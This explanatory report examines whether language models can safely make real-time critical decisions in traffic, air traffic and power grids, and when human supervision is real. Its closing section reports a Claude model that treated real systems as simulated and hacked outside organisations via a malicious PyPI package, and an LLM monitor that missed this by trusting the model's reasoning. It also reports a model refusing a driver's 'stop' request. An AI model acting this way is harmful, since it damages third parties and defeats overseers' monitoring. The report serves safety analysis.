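# AI in real-time critical decisions: traffic control, infrastructure and the limits of human supervision

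## Real-time critical decisions and how they are made today

A real-time critical decision has a short deadline, and a wrong or late decision can cause serious harm that is hard to undo. Road signals, air traffic control and power grids constantly require such decisions. Fairly simple machines make most of them today, and trained people make most of the rest. Large language models (AI models that produce text, including commands to other software) can now carry out long technical tasks on their own. This raises the questions of whether they could safely take over some of this work and how closely people would have to supervise them.

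Four properties set real-time critical decisions apart. They have a deadline, after which even a correct answer is useless. A mistake can kill people or destroy equipment. The effects are hard to undo in time. For example, an air traffic controller can cancel a bad heading only while the two aircraft are still far enough apart. Finally, each decision changes the situation for the next. Many important decisions lack one of these properties. An engineer who gets the thickness of a bridge girder wrong can also kill people, but has weeks to check the calculation. A share-trading program must decide within milliseconds, but its mistakes usually lose only money.

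Real-time decisions come in sequence, which is the property people most easily overlook. A slightly poor choice at 10:01 can leave a much harder problem at 10:03, and a test made of separate questions does not capture this.

Engineers describe this kind of work as a control loop. A sensor measures something, a person or device compares the measurement with what it should be and chooses a command, and an actuator (a motor, valve or switch) carries it out. This changes the physical world, and the loop starts again with a new measurement. A household thermostat works this way. The time allowed for each pass through the loop largely determines who or what can make the decision.

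### A signalled intersection

At an intersection, the decision is which traffic gets a green light and for how long. Signal engineers divide the work into phases, each timing the lights for one or more movements, such as northbound through traffic. The National Academies' *Signal Timing Manual, Second Edition* defines a cycle as one complete sequence of phases. The signal controller, a small computer in a roadside cabinet, steps through the phases.

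The *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*, an older guide from the US Federal Highway Administration, covers two basic ways to control traffic signals. Under pre-timed control, every interval has a fixed length. The signals need no detectors, so detector failures do not affect them, but they cannot respond to an unexpected queue. Under actuated control, detectors register waiting vehicles and place a "call" for the phase that would serve them. The green then lasts for at least a set minimum, typically 10 to 15 seconds for through traffic on a major road with a speed limit above 40 miles per hour, and 2 to 5 seconds for a left turn. Too short a minimum can cause rear-end collisions because drivers do not expect the light to change so soon. After the minimum, arriving vehicles extend the green until none has arrived for a set number of seconds, or until it reaches a set maximum while other traffic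 is waiting. The maximum also protects against a faulty detector that reports a vehicle continuously.

Nobody supervises these individual choices. Engineers choose the numbers in advance and the controller applies them all day.

Adaptive control adjusts signal timing as traffic changes. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *ITS Technologies at Signalized Intersections* (2025) reports a 2023 survey in which 36 percent of state highway districts with signals and 21 percent of local agencies with signals used it. Most of those districts, and about half of those local agencies, had it at fewer than a quarter of their intersections, while detectors were nearly universal. Adaptive timing can bring large gains. The department cites a pilot at four locations around Phoenix whose best result was a 51 percent cut in weekday travel times. Machine learning is also beginning to be used in signal timing.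 According to Smart Cities Dive's *North Carolina installs 2,500 AI-based traffic signals*, Flow Labs merges traffic data in a modelling system that the company says supports signal optimisation.

Traffic signal software mostly affects how long vehicles are delayed. The deadly error at an intersection is giving crossing traffic green lights at the same time, and a separate device in the signal cabinet, the conflict monitor, is designed to detect it.

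### Air traffic

Air traffic control contains two jobs with very different deadlines. In the FAA's *Traffic Management Overview*, the US Federal Aviation Administration gives air traffic controllers the primary task of separating aircraft, which they do by speaking directly with pilots. This is tactical control: second-by-second instructions such as a heading or a level to climb to. Traffic managers do flow planning, which means scheduling traffic ahead of time so that fewer conflicts arise. They look at the whole system and plan 2 to 8 hours ahead when storms threaten a region. (The FAA's own term "tactical traffic management" covers local measures less than two hours ahead, such as holding stacks, and is wider than tactical control.)

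*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes how NATS, the main British air traffic control provider, teaches the tactical job. In its basic course, trainees must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart sideways or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Two airliners flying straight at each other at 450 knots each close 5 nautical miles in 20 seconds, so trainees also learn to give instructions meant to keep aircraft separated even if no further instruction follows. To climb an aircraft through another's level, a controller might first stop it 1,000 feet below, so that both stay safe if the radio fails, and clear it higher only after their paths have crossed.

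That technique also shows how one decision limits the next, because the level that one aircraft now occupies is no longer free for another. Computers predict flight paths and flag possible conflicts for controllers, but they do not propose how to resolve them. Carvell and colleagues write that the job "remains a manual task" after more than five decades of research on automating it.

Flow planning has changed faster. The FAA's *Air Traffic Control System Command Center (ATCSCC)* lists its measures, which include reroutes, wider spacing between aircraft on a route, and ground stops that hold departures at the airport. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, reports that in November 2026 the agency extended an AI-supported planning tool called SMART to all 22 of its en route control centers. SMART combines about 200 streams of data on weather, flight paths,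 traffic and controller staffing to predict congestion. Specialists in Washington study the results and send recommendations to the national command center, which forwards them to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to use them. Controllers remain responsible for separation. The FAA credits the tool with helping to reroute 180 flights since September 21, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. More than two dozen members of Congress had asked the agency to suspend the first rollout until it answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight. The announcement of the expansion did not address their questions about testing and training.

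Those savings are evidence about delays and fuel. They reveal very little about how an AI system would cope with the 20-second problem.

### A power grid

A grid must match supply and demand at every moment, and its frequency shows how closely they match. In North America the target is 60 hertz (cycles per second). When demand exceeds supply, generators slow down slightly and the frequency falls. The loss of a generator causes such a fall somewhere every day, according to the *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's grid.

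Several loops respond, each slower than the one before. Protective relays detect short circuits and trigger circuit breakers within tens of milliseconds. When supply is lost, the heavy spinning parts of the generators first give up some of their energy, which slows the fall in frequency. Governors, which control a generator's speed much as cruise control does a car's, then act within milliseconds to seconds. They adjust output in proportion to the frequency error. With a typical "droop" setting of 5 percent, an error of 3 hertz (5 percent of 60) calls for the generator's full output, so a dip of 0.03 hertz calls for roughly 1 percent of it. If the frequency still falls to a preset value, under-frequency relays cut off preselected customers within seconds or less to save the rest of the system.

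In one disturbance that NERC plots for the western grid, the frequency reached its lowest point about ten seconds after a generator failed. No operator could have diagnosed the fault and chosen a remedy in that time.

Governors halt the fall but do not bring the frequency back to 60 hertz. That is the work of the next one to ten minutes, and here software and people share it. A system known as SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) collects measurements, typically every two to six seconds. Automatic generation control then calculates how far each operating area is from doing its share. Leaving aside small corrections, the formula for this "area control error" is:

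ACE = (actual net outflow − scheduled net outflow) − 10 × B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

B is the area's obligation to support the frequency, in megawatts per 0.1 hertz, and is negative by convention. In NERC's example, an area with a B of −50 has agreed to import 300 megawatts but is importing 310, while the frequency is 60.01 hertz. The extra imports contribute −10, the frequency term adds 5, and the error is −5. The area should therefore generate 5 megawatts more, even though the grid's frequency is slightly high. The software sends signals to raise or lower output, and a human dispatcher makes further adjustments by hand. Over ten minutes to hours, operators bring in reserves and prepare for the next failure.

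### Kinds of automation

The word "AI" covers several of the techniques at work in these examples, and the differences matter for safety.

With fixed logic, an engineer writes the rules. The actuated signal and the governor work this way, and anyone who can read the rules can work out what the device will do. Hawk, one of two experimental systems that Carvell and colleagues tested on simulated air traffic, is a much larger example. It is a decision tree built from expert interviews and training materials.

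With optimisation, the engineer sets a goal and limits, and an algorithm searches for a good solution. Falcon, the other system in that study, represents each flight as a series of waypoints and levels, and keeps adjusting them to find safe, efficient plans. Grid operators use optimisation to choose which generators should run. The search may be hard to follow, but a separate program can check whether the answer respects the limits.

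Predictive machine learning learns its rules from data. A model might forecast tomorrow's wind power or estimate whether a pump will soon fail, and a person or another program then decides what to do with the result. The model can become less accurate if the plant changes and the training data no longer reflects how it behaves.

Language models are also machine-learning systems, but they accept almost any request in ordinary language and reply the same way. An AI agent is software that can take actions, such as running a program, reading the result and choosing the next step. Many recent agents are built around a language model, but the term "agent" is older and broader. Carvell and colleagues, for example, call Hawk and Falcon agents, although neither is a language model.

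Designers often combine these techniques. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam et al., 2026) proposes a design for power grids in which the language model interprets the request, chooses the tools and explains the result. In this design, conventional solvers do every calculation, and a number reaches the operator only if it passes a separate check.

### How a language model produces an answer

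A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the text so far, it calculates a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. In the notation that Rojas and colleagues use, the probability of a whole text of T tokens is a product:

p(w₁, …, w_T) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(w_T | w₁, …, w_T₋₁)

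Each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it.

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) explains that the same question can produce different answers because developers usually build randomness into how the software picks each token. If a command is ten tokens long and the most likely token at each step has a probability of 99 percent, software that draws tokens according to their probabilities will produce the most likely version of the whole command about 90 percent of the time (0.99 to the tenth power). About one run in ten will differ somewhere, and the difference may be a harmless synonym or a digit in a heading. Operators can often reduce the randomness by having the software always take the most likely token. Answers, including wrong ones, then repeat much more closely, but a small change in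 how the question describes the situation can still lead to a different result.

This procedure does not enforce the laws of physics. A model learns which numbers tend to appear in texts about power flows, and Rojas and colleagues point out that a plausible but impossible schedule reads as fluently as a correct one. Training can make correct answers much more common, but it does not guarantee them.

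Speed is a separate limit. A model that takes one second to answer is far too slow for a protective relay's job but easily fast enough for a dispatcher's.

### Operational technology and the Purdue model

Engineers use the term "operational technology" (OT) for computers that measure or move physical equipment. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, attributes many of the differences between OT and office computing to the fact that OT logic acts directly on the physical world. A corrupted valve command, for example, can cause an explosion.

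Engineers commonly sort these systems with the Purdue model, which ranks them by distance from the equipment. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies from six other countries used the model to show where AI is already used or could be.

| Level | What is there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training predictive models |
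| 1 | Local controllers | Small predictive models that detect anomalies or help hold a known safe state |
| 2 | Control systems and operator screens for one process | Early warnings of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents for workflow, analysis of operating data |

Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data that the operator has exported from the control network. This division is common practice as of late 2025 rather than a technical barrier, although the same agencies also advise against giving safety decisions to language models. A model's output at level 4 normally has to pass through a person or another system before it can move equipment, while at level 1 it could do so directly.

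Two of the three cases fit the scheme reasonably well. A signal controller and a generator's governor belong at level 1, and automatic generation control belongs roughly at level 2. Tactical air traffic control fits badly because the "actuator" is a pilot who hears the instruction over the radio and can question it.

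## What makes AI use supervised or unsupervised

AI use is supervised if a person can understand, stop or change an AI decision before it does harm, and unsupervised if the decision takes effect and no person can correct it in time. By this definition, a system with a staffed control room is supervised only if someone there has a realistic chance of stepping in. These terms are unrelated to "supervised learning", a method of training models on labelled examples.

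Unsupervised use can still be safe. Actuated traffic signals and gener
governors already run unsupervised, and engineers accept this because they can check the devices' few fixed rules in advance.

### Five ways to share a decision

In the most cautious arrangement, the AI only recommends an action, and a person makes the decision and carries it out. The FAA's SMART tool is an example.

When each action needs approval, the AI prepares a command and the software sends it only after a person agrees. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) recommends this for restoring service after a failure and for reconfiguring infrastructure, where a mistake can cause major physical harm. If nobody answers, the command isn't sent. This protects against bad commands, but in an emergency doing nothing can also be a mistake.

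With a veto, the AI announces an action, waits for a set time and goes ahead unless a person objects. For example, a signal system might display a new timing plan for 30 seconds before loading it. This may look almost the same as approval on the operator's screen, but if the operator is on the phone and doesn't respond, the new plan starts. A system that required approval would keep the old plan in place.

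In monitoring with takeover, the AI acts continuously while a person watches and can take control. Sharma and Pursiainen use the common term "human on the loop" for this arrangement and consider it suitable for steady, routine operation. The person usually sees an action only after it has begun. CISA and its partner agencies urge caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

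In the last arrangement, people read the logs afterwards, look for errors and change the system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) classes such work as "systemic" oversight. Its example is a designer who watches for a model becoming less accurate over many tasks and eventually retrains it. This can prevent the next accident, but if an AI sends two aircraft to the same level at 10:01, a review at 17:00 comes too late for the people on board. AI use that people review only afterwards is therefore unsupervised, however thorough the review.

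Sharma and Pursiainen also describe a "human in command", who sets the goals, safety limits and rules within which the AI works. An engineer who chooses a signal's minimum green time does something similar. Such limits may improve safety more than a person watching a screen does, but individual decisions are still unsupervised because the person's work ends before the AI makes them.

Advice, approval, veto and monitoring can all be supervised use, but choosing one of them does not settle the matter.

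### What a supervisor needs

A supervisor needs relevant information, enough time, the skill to judge the situation and the authority to overrule the AI. The supervisor also needs some evidence that does not come from the AI.

Much of this follows the framework of Gaube and colleagues, who divide oversight into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring works only if signs of trouble are available and the person notices and interprets them correctly. Intervention works only if the person is able and willing to act and some available action would help. People easily forget that last condition. A dispatcher may have full authority to reject an AI's plan for restoring power but have no alternative.

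Independent evidence matters because an AI's explanation usually rests on the same data as its decision. Suppose a faulty sensor wrongly shows that a water tank is nearly empty. The AI proposes opening the inlet valve and explains that the reading is low. The operator can't find the error by studying this explanation, because it describes the reading accurately, but a second sensor or a call to someone at the tank would reveal it. CISA and its partners list "alternative sensor output" among the ways to give people a point to intervene when AI is changing control logic.

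A system can require human approval and still meet none of these conditions. Suppose a grid dispatcher must approve switching commands from an AI that sends 90 requests an hour. Checking a request properly against the network diagram takes two minutes, so the dispatcher can check at most 30 an hour and approves at least 60 without a proper check. The screen shows the AI's summary of the network but no raw measurements. The dispatcher has worked with the AI for three years and has rarely planned a switching sequence by hand. CISA and its partners warn that operators who depend on AI can lose the skills to run equipment without it. Management also counts rejected requests as delays, which gives the dispatcher a reason to approve them.

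A person is recorded as having approved all 90 commands, but in practice the AI has made at least 60 of the decisions alone. Gaube and colleagues call this an "illusion of human control", in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. They also mention productivity targets that reward quick acceptance. The problem would remain even if the dispatcher had no automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), because 90 two-minute checks do not fit into an hour.

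In September, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) told Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggests they ask, among other questions, whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations as well as normal ones. That is the right question, because supervisors have the most to do in abnormal operations, often when they have the least time.

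### The time budget

For a person to correct a decision in time, the following must hold:

sensing + model response + noticing + judging + acting ≤ time until harm becomes unavoidable

Sensing is the delay before the system has measured the problem. Acting is the time from pressing the button or speaking the order until the equipment has responded.

In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) had nine language models answer a pilot's radio calls. Median response times ranged from 0.26 seconds, for a small model on a local computer, to 1.74 seconds, for a larger one accessed over the internet. These were short radio messages, and a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning first will generally take longer.

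Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) when a pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead, and a person must approve the AI's decision to brake. If the AI takes 1.74 seconds to answer, the car covers about 24 metres in that time, leaving 16. Hard braking on a dry road, at a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, takes about 14 of those. The person has the remaining 2 metres, or about a seventh of a second, to notice the request, judge it and approve it. Nobody can do that, and the calculation doesn't include the time needed for sensing.

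The numbers for aircraft look more generous at first. The two head-on airliners described earlier take 20 seconds to close 5 nautical miles. Here is a budget for a controller who checks an AI's proposed instruction before passing it on:

| Step | Seconds | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the radar position | 5 | Assumed |
| Model response | 1.7 | Slowest median in the 2026 test |
| Controller notices the proposal | 3 | Assumed |
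| Controller judges it | 5 | Assumed |
| Controller speaks and pilot understands | 5 | Assumed |
| Crew and aircraft reach a descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute | 14 | One measured emergency |
| Total | 33.7 | |

The last figure comes from BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German accident investigators' account of a mid-air collision. After an automatic order to descend, the crew of a Boeing 757 took about two seconds to switch off the autopilot, and the aircraft needed another 12 to reach a descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute. So the sequence takes nearly 34 seconds when only 20 are available. By then the aircraft has only just reached that rate, at which gaining 1,000 feet of separation takes 40 seconds.

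The four assumed values are debatable, but halving them all would still leave a total of almost 25 seconds. The model's 1.7 seconds is the smallest item on the list, so a faster model would barely help. Removing the controller would save only part of the time, because the aircraft responds so slowly. The remedy is to decide earlier, because a controller who considers the same proposal ten minutes before the aircraft meet has ample time to reject it and find another.

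The arrangements use the available time differently. With advice and approval, all the steps happen one after another. A veto period must be long enough for a person to notice, judge and object, and all of it counts against the deadline. If a problem must be solved in 20 seconds, a 30-second veto period is impossible and a 3-second one is too short to be much use. Monitoring lets the AI act at once, which saves time when it is right, but its errors usually take longer to notice because the person may have to infer them from how the equipment behaves.

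The analysis so far has used median response times, which understate how slow the models can be. Ghazanfari and colleagues report medians and the range of the middle half of responses, but not how long the slowest responses took, which matters most for real-time critical decisions. If a system makes two decisions a minute and one response in a thousand takes 10 seconds, about three answers a day will be very late. During each of those responses, two jets flying head-on would get 2.5 nautical miles closer to each other. The median would be the same even if these late answers took a minute.

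Responses may also be slowest when they are most needed. For example, a large storm could lead many control centers to send requests to the same servers at once. CISA and its partners warn that adding AI to cloud-based control systems can cause transmission delays, and that AI may not meet the strict timing that operational technology needs. Designers therefore need an upper limit on response time that the system almost never exceeds, and a plan for when it does.

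Sharma and Pursiainen accept full automation, with safety limits and fallbacks, for balancing load within milliseconds, because people are physically too slow to do it. It would be more honest to call such a system unsupervised, and judge it as one, than to seat an operator in front of it and call it supervised.

### Cars with and without a driver

A car that steers and brakes for itself while a driver watches the road, ready to take over, is an example of monitoring with takeover, and it can meet every condition. The driver sees the road directly, knows how to drive and has a steering wheel and a brake pedal that override the software. The driver has a few seconds to correct the car if it drifts slowly towards the edge of its lane, but almost no time if it suddenly swerves towards a cyclist one metre away. A driver who is reading a message has no chance to correct it in either case. The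 same car can therefore switch between supervised and unsupervised use several times in one journey.

Suppose a robotaxi has no human driver, but remote staff can see through its cameras and tell it how to get round a blocked lane. The choice of route is supervised because the car can wait while a person studies the video and decides. If a child runs into the road, however, the car must brake long before a remote worker could receive the video, understand it and respond, so the braking is unsupervised even if someone is watching.

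The remote worker also has weaker evidence than a driver. If a dirty camera hides the child from the car, it hides the child from the remote worker too. Giving each car its own full-time remote supervisor would not change this.

So whether a robotaxi is supervised has to be asked separately for each kind of decision it makes, because the answer is often different for routing and for braking.

### The Überlingen collision

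Letting a person overrule a machine can make things less safe, contrary to the assumption behind the examples so far. This happened on July 1, 2002, over Überlingen in southern Germany. A Tupolev passenger jet flying west and a Boeing 757 cargo jet flying north were both at 36,000 feet and on course to collide. Both had an airborne collision avoidance system, called ACAS in aviation rules and usually TCAS by pilots.

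TCAS is a last defence for when air traffic control has failed. It works without equipment on the ground. Each aircraft's unit sends out radio signals, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply. The computer uses the replies to work out distance, closing speed and altitude, and then the time left until the closest approach. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a study of the accident, gives the thresholds above 20,000 feet. The crew hears a traffic warning at 48 seconds, a prompt to look out and prepare. At 35 seconds TCAS issues a resolution advisory, an order to climb or descend. If both aircraft have the system, their computers coordinate so one crew receives "climb" and the other "descend". Designers assumed that crews would reach a climb or descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute within five seconds.

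The last 50 seconds went as follows.

| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller in Zurich orders the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the order to descend |
| 19 | The controller places the other aircraft at the Tupolev's 2 o'clock, to its right; it is coming from the left |
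| 13 | The 757 crew reports its TCAS descent, while the controller is busy on another frequency |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb, but another crew member replied that the controller was guiding them down. The 757 crew followed their own TCAS instruction to descend, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

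The controller had authority and skill but little else that a supervisor needs. The controller was working alone, moving between two radar screens ten feet apart to handle a late arrival at another airport. Maintenance had disabled the visual conflict warning and the main telephone line, so a German controller who saw the danger could not get through. The controller first ordered a descent when it was already too late to guarantee the required separation, and also did not know what instructions the crews had received from TCAS.

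Each crew followed its training. The Tupolev's flight manual described the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an additional aid, while the 757 operator's manual clearly required crews to follow TCAS. The BFU found international and national rules on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory.

The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of impact. Without TCAS, the 757 would probably have stayed level, and the Tupolev would have passed well below it. If both crews had obeyed TCAS, one would have climbed while the other descended. Either source of instructions alone might have prevented the collision, which happened because there were two sources and no shared rule about which took priority.

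Three months later BFU recommended such a rule, and crews now follow it. *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, the European rule as published by the UK Civil Aviation Authority, requires pilots to respond immediately to an automatic order, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless the order would endanger the aircraft. IATA, the airlines' trade association, gives crews the same advice.

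One reason for the rule is that checking with the controller could use up the seconds the manoeuvre needs, according to the accident report. Another is coordination between the two aircraft. UK CAA's *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)* explains that a crew that ignores its order also limits the choices open to the other aircraft's system, which then protects that aircraft less well than if the first had carried no such equipment. An EASA safety bulletin also calls for flight manuals to give no weight to a crew's sighting of the traffic that contradicts the order.

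People still have a part in this decision. Pilots fly the manoeuvre, may refuse an order that would endanger their aircraft and, under the UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General*, remain responsible for doing whatever best averts a collision. But they no longer weigh up the two instructions in the moment, because regulators did so beforehand, with months to think and an accident report to read. When a deadline is short enough, people can exercise their authority better by choosing in advance which device to obey than by deciding at the time whether to obey it.

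The argument against unlimited human override is strong here because the alternative, TCAS, is a narrow, well-understood device. It gives only vertical orders, and only against aircraft that report their altitude. Its logic is fixed, and it gets its information independently of the controller whose errors it is meant to catch. A language model that proposed headings based on the controller's own radar picture would share few of these properties, so the argument does not extend to obeying machines in general.

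### EASA's levels of AI

EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority they have. Its latest scheme appears in Proposed Issue 03 of its AI concept paper, a draft published on June 3, 2026, and open for comment until August 12. The previous version, from 2024, gave guidance only for Levels 1 and 2. The new draft also explores Level 3, in which the human user may be remote or absent.

| EASA level | Who decides and acts | Nearest arrangement |
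|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | None |
| 1A and 1B | AI adds to what a person perceives (1A) or helps the person choose (1B); the person decides and acts | Advice only |
| 2A and 2B | AI can choose and carry out actions; the person oversees it and can override it at any time | Approval, veto or monitoring with takeover |
| 3A | AI has full authority; a person safeguards it from a distance | Monitoring with takeover, if time allows |
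| 3B | AI has full authority; no user is involved | Review afterwards, at most |

In the 2024 version, EASA separates Levels 1 and 2 by who carries out the action. The user carries out every action at Level 1, while the system may act at Level 2, whether the user or the system made the decision. An AI that suggests a heading for the controller to speak is at Level 1, and one that transmits the heading after the controller clicks is at Level 2. The controller's judgement may be identical in both cases, but the distinction is still useful because speaking an instruction takes a little thought and clicking takes almost none.

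At Level 2, the user is meant to have full oversight and may override the system "at any time", but the time budget determines whether they can. If a Level 2 system gives an aircraft a bad heading 20 seconds before a collision, the user is still allowed to override it but can't do so in time.

Level 3A is the hardest to classify. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the new draft, EASA proposes two forms of oversight for Level 3. With "remote" oversight, a person steps in only when the system raises an alert. This can work for problems the system recognises early, such as a failed sensor, but not for mistakes the AI fails to recognise, unless another device raises the alarm. With "delegated" oversight, an independent technical system monitors the AI in place of a person. Such a system may be quicker and more reliable than any human supervisor, and it may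 make the arrangement safe, but the AI is still unsupervised under the definition used here.

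## The argument against unsupervised decisions by language models

Nobody can yet work out in advance how a large language model will fail, as engineers can with a generator's governor. The argument against letting such a model make real-time critical decisions unsupervised builds on that difference:

1. Real-time critical decisions tolerate very few dangerous failures.
2. Language models fail in ways that nobody can yet predict, and nobody can yet show that the failures stay below a given rate.
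3. In real time, a wrong decision takes effect before anyone can reverse it.
4. Therefore, a language model should not make these decisions unless something catches its errors before they do harm.

The conclusion requires a check, but not necessarily a human one. If a language model ran the lights at an intersection and gave crossing traffic green at the same time, the conflict monitor in the cabinet could catch the error, as it does with today's controllers. The claim that a person must approve the model's commands also assumes that people catch enough of its errors in the time available, while the claim that nobody should use language models for such work at all assumes that nothing can catch them. Both assumptions need separate evidence because they are about the check rather than the model.

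### Who makes the argument

The most official version of this argument is December 2025 guidance from nine agencies in seven countries, including CISA. It concludes that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. The agencies mean physical safety, and their examples include systems that automate the flow of vehicle traffic. Their reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and that it can hallucinate, or invent a plausible but false answer.

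Operators are not obliged to follow this advice. It is also firmer than the reason given for it, since "may not be reliable enough" is a weaker claim than "almost certainly should not". The step from one to the other makes sense only if whoever wants to use the system must prove that it is reliable enough, which is a reasonable demand for decisions that can kill people. As checks, the agencies ask operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, and to keep a failsafe that returns the process to conventional automation or manual control.

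Carmakers have a more practical worry about using language models they did not build. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026), by a team from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, examined proposals to let language models turn a driver's spoken requests into vehicle commands. A company that builds its own machine-learning system can trace the training data and test every stage of development. If it buys a general-purpose model from an AI company, it controls neither the data nor the training and can barely inspect the result.

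The team also tested Talk2Drive, an open-source system in which speech recognition software transcribes the driver's words and a language model picks a command. They gave it 30 spoken commands with each of four models. The fastest model took 1.8 seconds on average from speech to command, and the slowest single response, from Gemini 3 Flash Preview, took 105 seconds. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo declined to help. In another run, the speech software returned an empty transcript for "Slow down and move to the right lane", and Claude Opus 4.5 still issued a command to change lanes to the left.

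Newer models have since replaced all four, and 30 commands are too few to show how often these failures happen. Feakins and colleagues offer the trial only as proof that they exist. They also report that the models agreed with a simple keyword rule 57 to 70 percent of the time, but this reveals little about safety because the rule was crude. Both the rule and all four models answered "Please speed up" with a lane change to the left. The team concludes that nobody can yet make a complete safety case for such a system, but it does not ask for a ban and allows that smaller or faster models could change its conclusion.

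Cummings's 2025 position paper, *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, goes furthest. It is mainly about weapons, but it proposes a moratorium on generative AI in every safety-critical system, meaning any that could directly or indirectly injure or kill someone. The moratorium would last until developers can reliably predict hallucinations and have real-world test facilities. Cummings argues that people most want AI in uncertain situations, and that a model that hallucinates adds to the uncertainty.

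Cummings thinks human supervision would not help much, because operators who receive a lot of false information under time pressure become overloaded and slip into automation bias. For this reason, and because of the argument above, Cummings calls for a ban. But Cummings gives little weight to automatic checks, which do not get overloaded in this way. Much of the paper's evidence also concerns GPT-4, which planned successfully in only about 12 percent of attempts in one study. That figure is now out of date, but the demand for a way to predict failures is still relevant.

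### How language models fail

"Unreliable" covers several different faults, and a check that catches one may miss another.

The best-known error of language models is inventing facts. A model might report a valve position that no sensor has measured, but an operator could catch this by checking the sensor. It is harder to spot when a model solves the familiar version of a problem instead of the altered one it was given, or accepts a false premise. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy, and these errors accounted for 8 percent of the wrong answers. An emergency can look very much like a routine situation with one detail changed, so a model might respond to the routine situation instead.

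That study is mainly about inconsistency. Its 544 questions consist of four variants each of 136 simple tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The researchers asked each model every question six times. On a single try, the five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time. But the probability of answering all four variants of a task correctly four times each, 16 answers in total, averaged only 86 percent. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest from questions that it sometimes got right.

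These results do not show that people are more consistent. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly, and individual human raters got 91 percent of the original versions right. The researchers did not ask the raters to repeat the task 16 times. The study does show that a small error rate adds up quickly. A system that makes two decisions a minute and gets 98 percent of them right makes a mistake every 25 minutes on average.

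Deadlines can make this worse, because they leave a model less time to reason. Reducing GPT-6.2 Astra's reasoning effort to low cut its score for 16 correct answers from 92 to 74 percent. Gemini 4 Neon's score did not fall, so each model needs its own test. Visual perception errors made up 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these. That is a bigger problem for a model that monitors an intersection through a camera than for one that receives aircraft positions as numbers.

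A model that is good at its task can also do serious harm while pursuing it. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

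Throughout, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. Anthropic restarted the model from various points in the record with stronger clues that the system was real. The model then acknowledged possible real-world harm more often, but it still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies that saw the same outputs without the preceding history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic calls the two faults "biased reasoning" and "recklessness".

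Anthropic had seen no sign of anything this severe in its tests before release, and afterwards it could not find a single root cause. This strongly supports the claim that nobody can yet predict how these models fail, because few outsiders will ever know a model as well as its developer does.

The four incidents are weaker evidence about how a model would run a substation, because they all happened in hacking exercises without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products. The company found no attempt at concealment and thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. A grid operator should still worry that a model might treat a real alarm as an exercise. Anthropic suggests that its models may lean towards assuming a simulation because so much of their training takes place in one, and an operator would also want to train and test a model on a simulator before connecting it to the grid.

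The same investigation shows how a check can fail. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, itself built on a language model, flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, because it too accepted the claim that everything was simulated. When it could see only the instructions, commands and results, it flagged about 50 percent.

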